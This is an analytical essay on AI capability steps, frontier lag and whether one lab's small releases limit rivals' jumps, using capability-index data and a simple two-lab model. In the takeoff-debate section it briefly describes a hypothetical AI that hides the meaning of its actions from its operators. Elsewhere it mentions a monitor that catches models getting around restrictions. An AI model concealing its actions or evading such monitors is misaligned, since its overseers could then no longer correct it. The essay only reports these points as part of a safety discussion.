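# Whether one AI developer's small capability steps limit the step size of the whole industry

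## What is a capability step, and whose steps are being compared?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind improve their AI models in separate releases. Each new model can usually write, reason or program somewhat better than the one before it, and that improvement is a capability step. A developer can partly control the size of its steps by releasing a slightly stronger model every few months or by working for longer and releasing a much stronger one. The argument for small steps is that problems then appear while people can still manage them. But a developer controls only its own models, and society is affected by the models of every developer. If one company takes small steps, the largest jump in the industry might become smaller, or another company might make that jump instead.

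People often talk about AI progress in generations, which roughly follow the whole version numbers of a well-known series, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). According to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more training compute (the total calculation used in training) for each whole number. But GPT-5 probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that extra work in the last stages of training was more worthwhile than making the model larger. So neither the version number nor the amount of training compute is a good guide to how much better a model is.

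A model generation is also a poor unit for a step. GPT-4 was a sharp improvement on GPT-3, but the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI releases GPT-5* pointed out that GPT-5 was not a similar leap over competing systems or even over recent OpenAI models. OpenAI had released several intermediate models by then, so users already had most of the improvement.

### The case for small steps

Part of the case for small steps is that lessons from one model may carry over to the next. Before and after a release, a developer learns how a model misbehaves, which safeguards people get around, and which tests fail to catch a problem. If the next model is only a little stronger, most of its failures will probably be familiar, and the developer will have tried the fixes on a similar model. After a large jump, the old tests may no longer be informative. Even a small step doesn't guarantee that the lessons carry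 over, because a dangerous skill can appear within a small overall improvement.

The rest of the case is that everybody else needs time to adapt. Software firms have to repair security holes, regulators have to write rules, and schools and employers have to change how they work. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Selected partners were already using it to find and fix bugs before the public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The resulting repair work appears to come from one advance, and a smaller advance would presumably have spread it over more months.

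Both benefits require time between steps. Ten small steps in ten weeks would leave a safety team or a regulator little better off than one large step.

### Frontier, own step and pace

The *frontier* is the highest capability of any model released by a given date. A *frontier step* is how much a release raises the frontier, and it is zero if the new model doesn't beat the best earlier one. An *own step* is the difference in capability between a developer's new model and that developer's previous best.

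The two can differ greatly. The table below uses Epoch AI's index scores as of September 1, 2026. The index is explained further down.

| Model | Release | Score | Developer's previous best | Own step | Frontier step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150.0 | 147.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | 152.6 | 133.0 | 19.5 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 162.5 | 157.7 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
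| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 157.3 | 151.0 | 6.3 | 0 |

Meta's own step was by far the largest of these, but it did not move the frontier because OpenAI already had a model that scored about six points higher. For GPT-5, the developer's step and the frontier's step are the same because OpenAI held the frontier before and after the release.

*Pace* is capability gained per unit of time, and it can stay the same while step size changes. Suppose two developers each gain 12 points in a year. One releases a model every two months, each 2 points better than the last, while the other releases a single model at the end of the year that is 12 points better. Their pace is the same, but the second developer's step is six times as large. If the second developer halved its pace but kept its yearly schedule, its step would still be 6 points, three times as large as the first developer's, so promising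 to go slower is different from promising to take smaller steps.

### Inside the company and outside it

For a developer's safety team, the step is the gap between a new model and the strongest one the team has already studied, whether or not that earlier model was released. The public experiences a step on release day, and its size depends on how far the new model exceeds anything already available from any company. There can also be a hidden step between training and release, when the company's staff are using a stronger model but the public frontier has not moved. The frontier that includes unreleased models is called the *internal frontier*.

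These steps can differ in size. A company could train five models in a row, each slightly better than the last, and release only the fifth. Its safety team would then see several small steps, while the public would see one large one. Or the company could make one large jump in private and release weakened versions gradually. That would give the public smaller steps, but the safety team would still have faced the whole jump at once.

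Mythos Preview shows the difference in rough numbers. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees got access on February 24, 2026, citing the model's system card (a document on its capabilities and risks). They may not have had the same version that the card describes. Partners got access on April 7. Epoch has no score for the model, but scaling01 estimated one of 161 (90% interval 158 to 166), about six points above Claude Opus 4.6, the best model Anthropic had released by that February. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has a similar score, on June 9. OpenAI had released a model nearly as good by then, so the advance was about six points for Anthropic's staff in February but less than one point for the public in June.

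There have been hidden steps before. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* recounts that ChatGPT rested on technology that was already nearly a year old when it launched in late 2022. After GPT-4, competition pushed companies to release models almost as soon as they had trained them. The Mythos dates suggest that the delay between training and release can grow again.

### How to measure a step

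No single test can measure AI progress over several years. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a score, is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones, and at either extreme its scores no longer distinguish between models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks, 41 of them in the June 2026 version, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index is based on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch wrote with researchers and funding from Google DeepMind, though Epoch runs the index independently.

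The method comes from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model *m* should get on a benchmark *b*:

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, or ECI score, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, which is how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the models' benchmark scores. Two models' ECI scores can therefore be compared even if the models took different tests, as long as enough other models link those tests.

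The zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary. Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences on the scale are meaningful. The same difference can produce a larger gain on one benchmark than on another. In Epoch's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A rise from 140 to 150 should lift a model from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

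Index points can also be translated into the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 24 points apart, which by that rule means tasks some 27 times longer, and Epoch AI gives the measured ratio as 25. A 2-point step would mean tasks about a third longer. The rule was based on the models available at the time and may not hold for later ones.

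Epoch's scores have two defects as a way to compare steps. First, their error is often larger than the steps themselves. Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so a frontier step of 0.8 might be zero or several points. Second, the scores shift whenever Epoch refits the model to new data. In Epoch AI's table from late May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model in the world when it was released in February. In the September data it was not, so a small frontier step disappeared. Large steps survive such revisions, but they make any ranking of small steps unreliable.

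A single overall score can also hide a jump in one field. According to scaling01, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading models in programming but trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity for this reason. For safety, a gain in one field may matter more than the average gain, since a model that gained 2 points overall but 10 in cyberattack would not be a small step for the people who defend networks. Developers can also train towards popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of freely downloadable models do so more aggressively than others, which would inflate their models' scores. A model also needs at least four usable benchmark results to get a score, so most of the internal frontier has none.

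The frontier rises in steps because it stays flat until a new release beats the record, even if the work behind that release went on steadily for months. Epoch AI puts the average pace at 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) came out, against 6 points a year for models without that ability. At a given pace, the size of each step depends on how often the record is broken. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but since February 2024 the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises about 2 points in seven weeks. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* argues that frequent releases with small gains have made progress feel slower than it is, which is a drawback for anyone who wants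 small steps so that institutions will react to them.

### Lag, and those who follow

*Lag* is the time since the frontier was at a trailing model's current level, and one can compute it from past releases. The forward-looking gap is the time the trailing developer will need to reach today's frontier. It is a forecast that depends on how fast that developer improves. If the trailing developer improves more slowly than the leader did, the forward-looking gap is longer than the lag.

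Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored between two OpenAI models released on February 5 and March 5 of that year. From those dates, scaling01 calculated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The same analysis projected that Moonshot would match the estimated level of Mythos Preview about 8.6 months after that model's April launch, with a range of 7 to 10.6 months.

Even the backward-looking figure depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI compared the best *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, with the frontier on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. The average lag was four months if catching up meant that the older leader was no longer clearly better, and six months if it meant having a higher score than the older leader. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, which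 is closer to the six-month estimate.

A *fast follower* is a developer that reaches the leader's level some months later, largely by reusing what the leader has shown to work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how several companies had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1, sometimes using several times less training compute. Followers can also use *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs, to transfer part of an expensive model's ability to a cheaper one.

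Such borrowing makes the steps of different companies depend on one another, because a leader's release can improve its rivals' next models as well as its own. Suppose one developer keeps its steps small, or holds back by training, using or releasing a stronger model later than it could. Does the largest frontier step that society faces become smaller, or does another developer take a step of the same size? The answer could differ between the public frontier and the internal one, since a developer that delays a release but keeps training has held back only the public frontier.

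## When would one lab's small steps make the industry's largest step smaller?

The case for small steps at the frontier grew out of a debate about *takeoff*, the transition from AI that is roughly as capable as people to AI that is far more capable. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that this transition would probably be gradual. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. Christiano also thought that an AI slightly worse than an extremely intelligent one would have almost the same effect on economic growth and military power. The extremely intelligent AI would then arrive in a world that had already changed a great deal.

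He expressed this as a prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3% he took as the starting point. According to the blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

Christiano expected smooth progress because developers try to make their systems useful, and a slightly worse system is already useful enough to be worth building. His prediction doesn't require any developer to hold back. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) made a similar idea company policy. OpenAI planned to deploy a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from each, to avoid having only "one shot to get it right" with a very powerful one. A gradual transition would also give people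 and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes were still low.

OpenAI expected that this would require developers to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. It also suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point have to agree to limit the growth of training compute.

Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasted two views of progress. If AI becomes powerful suddenly, today's systems are only practice for that moment, and developers should treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to justify. OpenAI said this was why it initially withheld its language model GPT-2 in 2019. If progress is continuous, developers learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one in use. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disputed the history.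 According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argued that OpenAI was already following the gradual approach, because it had been cautious with GPT-2 by releasing it to the public in small stages.

### What the argument assumes

Neither Christiano nor OpenAI explained how one lab's small steps would protect people from another lab's large one. For that to work, several things have to be true:

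- Models of intermediate capability show the problems of stronger models in a milder form.
- Developers, governments and firms use the time between releases to deal with those problems.
- The lab that takes small steps is at or near the frontier, so its releases raise the level from which a rival's jump starts.
- Those releases do not improve the rival's next model by as much as they raise the frontier.
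- What people learn from the cautious lab's models also applies to the rival's model.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disputed the idea that intermediate models give proportionate warning. In the written exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he accepted that every powerful AI will have a predecessor that is almost the same technically, but denied that the predecessor must have almost the same effects. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, was almost critical an hour before it went critical, yet earlier nuclear experiments had produced little net power. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo contained little that was technically new, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. His most worrying example was an AI that can hide what it is doing. If it could conceal 95% of the meaning of its actions, it would still have a reason to behave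 well, because its operators would catch it if it didn't. It would lose that reason once it could conceal everything.

The two also disagreed about evolution. Humans differ little from chimpanzees biologically but have far more influence on the world, so a small step seems to have had an enormous effect. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, while AI developers do select for it and should therefore get smoother progress. Yudkowsky replied that the example still shows that a small change in design can add many abilities at once, whatever the process selects for.

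AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* is closer to Christiano's view. Other technologies very rarely make large jumps, and the research group found no convincing argument that AI is more likely to, though it considers the question open. If most failures get worse gradually, small steps give useful warning. They give much less warning of a failure that begins at a threshold, since a step of 3 points can cross the threshold just as a step of 12 can. Small steps would still make it easier to find which change caused the failure.

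There is also some confusion about what "continuous" means, and MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* criticised OpenAI for not making it clear. AI Impacts counts an advance as a discontinuity if it puts a measure well above its past trend, and expresses the jump's size as years of progress at the past rate. Suppose the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, as the Epoch Capabilities Index recently has, and then doesn't move for a year. A release 12 points above the old record would leave the frontier slightly below its trend, so AI Impacts would not count it as a discontinuity. Yet the public would get about ten months' worth of progress in one day. Progress can therefore be continuous over the years without being gradual for the people who have to deal with each release.

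People also might not use the extra time. Yudkowsky pointed to the Covid pandemic, when regulators kept to their usual pace and rich countries did little to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own supply. The repair work that followed Mythos Preview is more encouraging, but software firms then had specific faults to fix and an obvious interest in fixing them.

### A model with two labs

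A simple model shows when one lab's releases make another's jump smaller. If $F$ is the frontier just before a release and $C_{\text{new}}$ is the new model's capability, then

$$\text{frontier step} = \max(0,\ C_{\text{new}} - F)$$

This example uses invented numbers. Labs A and B have each released a model at 100. B will release a model at 112 in month 12, whatever A does. The table shows four things A could do before then.

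| Lab A's choice | Best release before B's | Frontier steps during the year | Largest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases nothing stronger | 100 | 12 | 12 |
| Releases 103 | 103 | 3, 9 | 9 |
| Releases 103, 106 and 109 | 109 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| Trains 103, 106 and 109 but withholds them | 100 | 12 | 12 |

The frontier rises by 12 points in every case, and A's releases only divide that rise into more steps. Three releases from A divide it into four steps, which cannot all be smaller than 3 points, so spacing the releases evenly makes the largest step as small as possible.

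A's steps are 3 points in both the second and third rows, but the largest step the public faces is 9 in one and 3 in the other because A makes a different number of releases. If A went straight to 109 in a single release, B's step would again be 3, but A would itself have jumped 9. B's jump depends on how far A has advanced in total, so the size of A's individual steps determines only whether A makes a large jump of its own.

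If A withholds its stronger models, only its own staff get the small steps. If A then releases its model at 109 a month after B releases one at 112, A's release doesn't move the frontier.

The table leaves out timing. If A released all three models in the two weeks before B's release, the numbers would be the same, but users and regulators would have almost no time to respond.

### What changes when the rival learns from the releases

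So far B's model has been the same whatever A does. In reality, B might train on the outputs of A's models, copy A's methods, or learn from A's success which approach is worth the money. *Pass-through* is the share of A's advance that carries over to B's next model. If pass-through is two thirds, A's 9-point advance adds 6 points to B's model, which reaches 118 instead of 112. The best earlier release is A's, at 109, so the frontier step is 9 points, compared with 3 without pass-through.

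The general result follows in two lines. Let both labs start at $F_0$. Let $a$ be the total advance that A has released before B's launch, $b$ the advance B would make if A stood still, and $p$ the pass-through. B's new model then has the capability

$$C_B = F_0 + b + p\,a$$

The best earlier release is A's, at $F_0 + a$. Subtracting it gives B's frontier step:

$$C_B - (F_0 + a) = b - (1 - p)\,a$$

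If this is negative, the step is zero. A's advance therefore makes B's frontier step smaller by $(1-p)$ times that advance. With $b = 12$ and $a = 9$, different values of pass-through give these results:

| Pass-through | B's new model | B's frontier step | Rise of the frontier over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 112 | 3 | 12 |
| 1/3 | 115 | 6 | 15 |
| 2/3 | 118 | 9 | 18 |
| 1 | 121 | 12 | 21 |
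| 4/3 | 124 | 15 | 24 |

At a pass-through of 1, B's jump is as large as if A had released nothing, and it takes the public to a level 9 points higher. Above 1, A's advance makes B's jump larger. This might happen if A showed that a new training method works and B had many more chips to run it on. Estimating pass-through requires evidence about actual followers, and it probably varies between them.

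High pass-through also means that A must advance much faster to keep B's step small. To reduce B's step to 3 points when pass-through is two thirds, A would have to advance by 27 points in the year instead of 9. B would then reach 130, and the frontier would have risen by 30 points, more than twice its recent yearly pace. B's step would be small, but institutions would have lost much of the time they needed to adapt.

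Some people would accept a faster pace in exchange for smaller jumps later. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for this trade partly on the premise that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can then study the dangerous systems themselves instead of guessing what they will be like. In the two-lab model, though, that reasoning only helps if the faster pace makes later jumps smaller, which it doesn't when pass-through is close to 1.

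Pass-through can differ between releases. A rival needs time to learn from a model, so a release shortly before the rival's launch can do little to improve the rival's model. The average of two thirds in the example could mean that B fully absorbed A's first two releases but that the third came too late. In that case, the third release accounts for the whole reduction from 12 points to 9. The most useful releases would come early enough for the public to respond but too late for B to build on them. Such a period may not exist, since a company with a training run already under way may be able to react faster than a government.

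Withholding a model can also backfire if a competitor learns the methods behind it, which the first table doesn't show. B cannot train on the outputs of a model it cannot use, but it can still learn about methods from publications or from staff who change employers. If two thirds of A's advance reached B this way while A's models stayed private, B would release a model at 118 when the best public model was still at 100, a step of 18 points. A would have done better to release its models or to keep its methods secret as well.

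The model leaves out B's reactions. B might speed up, wait, or stockpile chips and data for later, and any of these would change $b$ or the release date.

The example also has only two labs. With more labs, the best earlier release may come from someone else, and A then shrinks B's step only by the amount it is ahead of that release. If a third lab has already released a 107, A's 109 takes just 2 points off B's step. This happened with Claude Fable 5, whose jump was smaller because OpenAI's best model was already nearly as good. In a crowded field, one lab's absence may make little difference, since another lab's releases fill most of the gap.

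### What a lab's own limit can achieve

A limit on A's own steps does not restrict other developers. If A promises never to advance by more than 3 points at a time, B can still release its 112. The promise guarantees that A will not cause the largest jump, but that jump could still be large.

Anthropic uses similar reasoning about pauses. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, says that catastrophic risk depends on several developers. If one paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separates the plans it expects to carry out regardless of competitors from its recommendations for the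 whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It has also made some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

This was a smaller change than it may seem. According to a personal post about the update, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy had always allowed it to revise key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. The reasoning is convenient for a company that wants to keep developing AI, although that doesn't make it wrong.

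Frequent small steps avoid part of Anthropic's objection, because a lab that takes them can keep its place near the frontier. When the frontier gains 14 points a year, a lab that limits itself to 3-point steps needs a new model about every eleven weeks to keep up. If it releases only two a year, it gains 6 points and falls another 8 behind each year, so its releases soon stop affecting the frontier step.

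A lab that starts behind has the same difficulty. Suppose A begins at 94 instead of 100 and releases models at 97, 100 and 103. It still advances 9 points in three small steps, but only the last release raises the frontier. B's release at 112 then raises the frontier by 9 points instead of 3.

So a limit on step size benefits the public only if the lab keeps pace with its rivals, which means spending about as much as they do and giving them more to learn from. An agreement between labs would instead lower $b$, the advance that B makes by itself, which reduces the frontier step whatever the pass-through is. It could also give people more time. OpenAI has continued to call for something of this kind in *Built for broad benefit*, which proposes an organisation that would let the world take coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when necessary.

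### Does a smaller frontier step help the rival's own safety team?

Even when A's releases reduce B's frontier step to 3 points, B's own step is still 12. Its engineers built their tests, monitoring and safeguards around a model at 100, and now have to handle one at 112. Pass-through makes this worse by increasing B's own step to $b + p\,a$, which is 18 points if pass-through is two thirds. A's advance can make this step larger but never smaller. Meta was in a similar position with Muse Spark, which was far stronger than Meta's previous best, although a model better than Muse Spark was already public.

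This matters because some dangers arise before release. Employees could misuse a new model, or the model could take harmful actions during training and testing, when B's own staff and systems are the only protection.

But B's staff can learn something from other companies' models. They can pay for access to A's 109, run their own tests on it, and find out which tests are now too easy and which kinds of misuse have become possible. In that sense, the gap between their new model and the strongest one they have studied is 3 points. But they usually cannot look inside A's model or see how A trained it, and they have not run it with access to their own company's systems. They would probably be better prepared to judge what their new model can do than to predict how it will behave. I think the objection therefore holds for much of the work inside B, but the public still gets most of the benefit.

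### Do lessons from one lab's models apply to another's?

Experience with A's models helps B only if B hears about it and B's model fails in similar ways. Even for its own models, OpenAI describes insights from earlier models or different training methods as "useful but not definitive" for later systems. Lessons should carry over less reliably between companies that use different data and methods.

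Some lessons are easier than others for a rival lab to use. OpenAI has described turning a deployed model's failures into adversarial tests, which are designed to provoke the same failures again. Improving the model on those tests also made it behave more safely in real use. For example, OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember helped them stay within their limits. Another lab could check its own model for that weakness within days of reading about it. OpenAI also built a monitor that reviews everything a model does during a task for signs that it is getting around a restriction. A rival could copy the idea but would have to build and test the monitor for its own systems.

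A decides whether to publish what it learns, and B decides whether to act on it. OpenAI says it publishes safety research and provides evaluation tools to the field, which lets other developers learn from some of its work. But a company has reasons to keep the details of an incident private, especially if they would embarrass it or help attackers, and a rival in a hurry may not repeat the tests.

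The more B copies from A, the more alike their models are likely to be, and the more B should be able to learn about its own model from A's safety findings. But higher pass-through also means that A's releases reduce B's frontier step by less. A cautious lab may therefore find it hard both to shrink its rivals' jumps and to give them good advance knowledge of how their models will fail.

Much of the adaptation outside the labs does not depend on this similarity. It requires only that A's model could do roughly what B's will do, and that people had time to respond. If a software firm repairs a security hole because A's model found it, B's model cannot use that hole either, however B trained it. Similarly, a school that has changed its exams because students can get essays from an AI is also prepared for students who get essays from B's model.

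## Who has taken the industry's largest steps so far?

OpenAI has taken the largest frontier steps since GPT-4, judging by Epoch AI's scores of September 1, 2026. If releases by one developer on the same day count as one, the record has risen 17 times since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The six largest frontier steps were:

| Release | Developer | Date | Previous record holder | Frontier step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
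| o1-preview and o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 6.6 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | November 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | o3-pro (OpenAI) | 2.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 2.4 |

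The September 2024 release raised the record from 130.0 to 136.6, and o1 raised it to 142.7 three months later. The median step was 2.0 points. The two large steps together account for about a third of the frontier's rise since GPT-4. They are also the only ones that clearly exceed the error in the scores, because in every other case the new model's 90% interval overlaps with the old record holder's.

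OpenAI set 12 of the 17 records, and those added 29 of the 36 points the frontier gained. Google DeepMind's two records added about 5 points and Anthropic's three about 2.

GPT-4 itself was probably a larger step than any of these. Epoch's public index has no scores for models released before 2023, so the exact size of that step can't be calculated. But a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored 113, 13 points below GPT-4. Both scores are uncertain by several points.

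### What was new in o1

Earlier language models usually answered at once unless a user asked them to work step by step. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. In this method, a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model learns to split a problem into parts, check its intermediate results and drop approaches that aren't working. It can also answer hard questions better when allowed to reason for longer.

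This brought a large gain without a larger model. The smaller o1-mini even scored slightly higher than o1-preview, though the difference is within the margin of error. The comparison is cleaner for the Chinese company DeepSeek, because it built its reasoning model R1 on its ordinary model V3. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3, and Epoch AI estimates that R1's total training compute was only about 6% greater.

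OpenAI also tried adding scale with GPT-4.5, the largest model in its GPT series, which came out in February 2025. It used about 18 times as much training compute as GPT-4 and scored 11.4 points higher. Even if the extra compute produced the whole gain, a 6.6-point gain would have required about five times as much compute. GPT-4.5 did not advance the frontier, because o1 had scored 5 points higher ten weeks earlier.

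Progress also sped up at about the same time. Epoch AI found that the best score had grown 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before, and roughly links this to reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. But the estimated start of the speedup is five months before the release of the first o1 models, so reasoning models may not explain all of it.

The new method's efficiency only partly explains why its frontier steps were so large. GPT-4.5 beat the latest version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model without reasoning training, by 8.3 points, which is more than the 7.6 points by which o1-mini had beaten GPT-4o. But if nobody had developed reasoning models, GPT-4.5 would have raised the frontier by only 1.8 points, because Google and Anthropic had also been improving their ordinary models, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash already stood at 135.8. All the large developers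 were scaling up their models, so their releases divided the gain into small steps.

OpenAI was initially alone in the lead on reasoning. No other company's model beat o1-mini until DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and R1 never held the record because o1 was already 3 points better. According to Epoch AI, every record holder since 2023 has come from the United States. OpenAI had also been alone in the lead with GPT-4, which used roughly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3. The best model from another company in Epoch's data at the time, Meta's LLaMA-65B, scored only 110. This suggests that scale can also produce a very large frontier step if one developer is far ahead in using it.

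OpenAI took one or two points off the largest step by releasing o1-preview and o1-mini before o1. Without those two models, o1 would have raised the frontier by 7.5 points, measured from a Google model that came out six days before the version of o1 that Epoch scored. If o1 is dated to its first appearance on December 5, the step would have been 8.4 points. The early releases also gave people three months to get used to reasoning models before a much stronger one arrived.

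### How often the lead changes

From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the top place in turn and stayed there for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, which suggests that companies overtook one another more often than they did. Epoch's September data also contain 17 changes, but in eight of them one OpenAI model replaced another, and in the other nine the record passed from one company to another.

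OpenAI held the record for 73% of the time between February 2024 and September 2026. Google DeepMind lost the record to OpenAI twice in 2025, first after 16 days and then after 23 days. Anthropic held it for two longer periods, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

The longest leads mostly followed the largest steps. GPT-4 led for 352 days, o1 for 98 and o1-mini for 96, presumably because rivals had further to go to catch up. The exception is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which raised the record by only 1.2 points but led for 84 days, until o1-preview and o1-mini made the largest jump in the table.

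These counts include every change of leader, even when the increase is well within the margin of error. Epoch AI notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

### Removing one developer at a time

Deleting one developer's models from the data and recalculating the steps gives a simple estimate of how much its releases reduced everyone else's steps. This requires Epoch's full list of models, not just the record holders, because other models would have held the record without the deleted ones. The table shows the steps that change most, along with o1's. A dash means the release itself has been deleted.

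| Release | Actual step | Without Anthropic | Without Google | Without OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 0.3 | – | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| o1-preview and o1-mini (September 2024) | 6.6 | 7.6 | 6.6 | – |
| o1 (December 2024) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | – |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.4 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 2.8 | 2.8 | – | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.8 | – |
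| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 0.8 | – | 0.8 | 4.8 |

Anthropic's releases made little difference to the size of other companies' steps up to September 1, 2026. Without them, the step of September 2024 would have been about one point larger, and no other step would have grown by more than about 0.3. Anthropic had the best model just before o1-preview and o1-mini came out, but it was only one point better than OpenAI's GPT-4o. (If one uses only the record holders, the step grows to 7.8 instead of 7.6, because a slightly better version of GPT-4o from August 2024 never held the record.)

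Google's two short periods at the top had more effect. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 would have raised the frontier by 4.4 points instead of 2.4. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the step to GPT-5.2 Pro would have been more than twice as large. But removing Google would not change the largest step, because Google had no model close to the frontier when the first o1 models came out.

Removing OpenAI, which took the largest steps, eliminates both o1 steps but lowers the largest step only from 6.6 points to 6.1. Google then takes the largest step in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, because the best earlier model from any company other than OpenAI scored 146.9. The frontier on September 1, 2026 does not change, since Claude Fable 5 held the record on that date. On these figures, OpenAI's absence would mainly have changed who took the largest step and when.

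That conclusion assumes that every other company would have released the same models on the same dates, which in the two-lab model means zero pass-through. Pass-through was probably higher, since several companies produced reasoning models within months of seeing o1 work. Without that example, Google might have adopted the method later, and Gemini 3 Pro might have been weaker. But Google might also have discovered reasoning models by itself and taken the large step that OpenAI took. OpenAI's researchers and chips would also have been used elsewhere. The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic. If OpenAI learned anything useful from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini would have been weaker without it, and the figure of 7.6 is too high.

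OpenAI's frequent releases, more than its rivals' models, kept the largest step of spring 2026 small. Between December 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI set four records, with GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. If it had skipped its February and March releases, GPT-5.5 Pro would have raised the frontier by 5.8 points, nearly as much as o1 did, instead of 3.2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 would then have held the previous record, but it was less than one point better than GPT-5.2 Pro.

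### GPT-6 Astra and the changing scores

The September data end just before GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on September 3, 2026. Epoch AI later gave it a score of 167, about 4.5 points above Claude Fable 5, which would be the largest step since o1. But Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 two days before Astra, and the step was smaller if that model scored higher than Fable 5. Without Anthropic's models, the previous record would have been GPT-5.5 Pro's, and Astra's step would have been about 5.3 points. This is probably the clearest case of Anthropic reducing a rival's step, although the size of the reduction depends on Fable 5.1's score.

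The choice of index also matters here. Artificial Analysis (2026), which evaluates models with an index of its own, found that Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first place. On that index Astra's frontier step was zero, even though it scored 6 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. (A point on one index is not worth the same as a point on the other.)

The frontier may have moved again since then. An undated chart on the website Globaia, based on Epoch's index, shows it at 174, with the lead changing between labs 12 times. The chart also gives GPT-4 a score of 122, compared with 126 in Epoch's September data, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable. If they are, some release after Astra could have been as large a step as o1.

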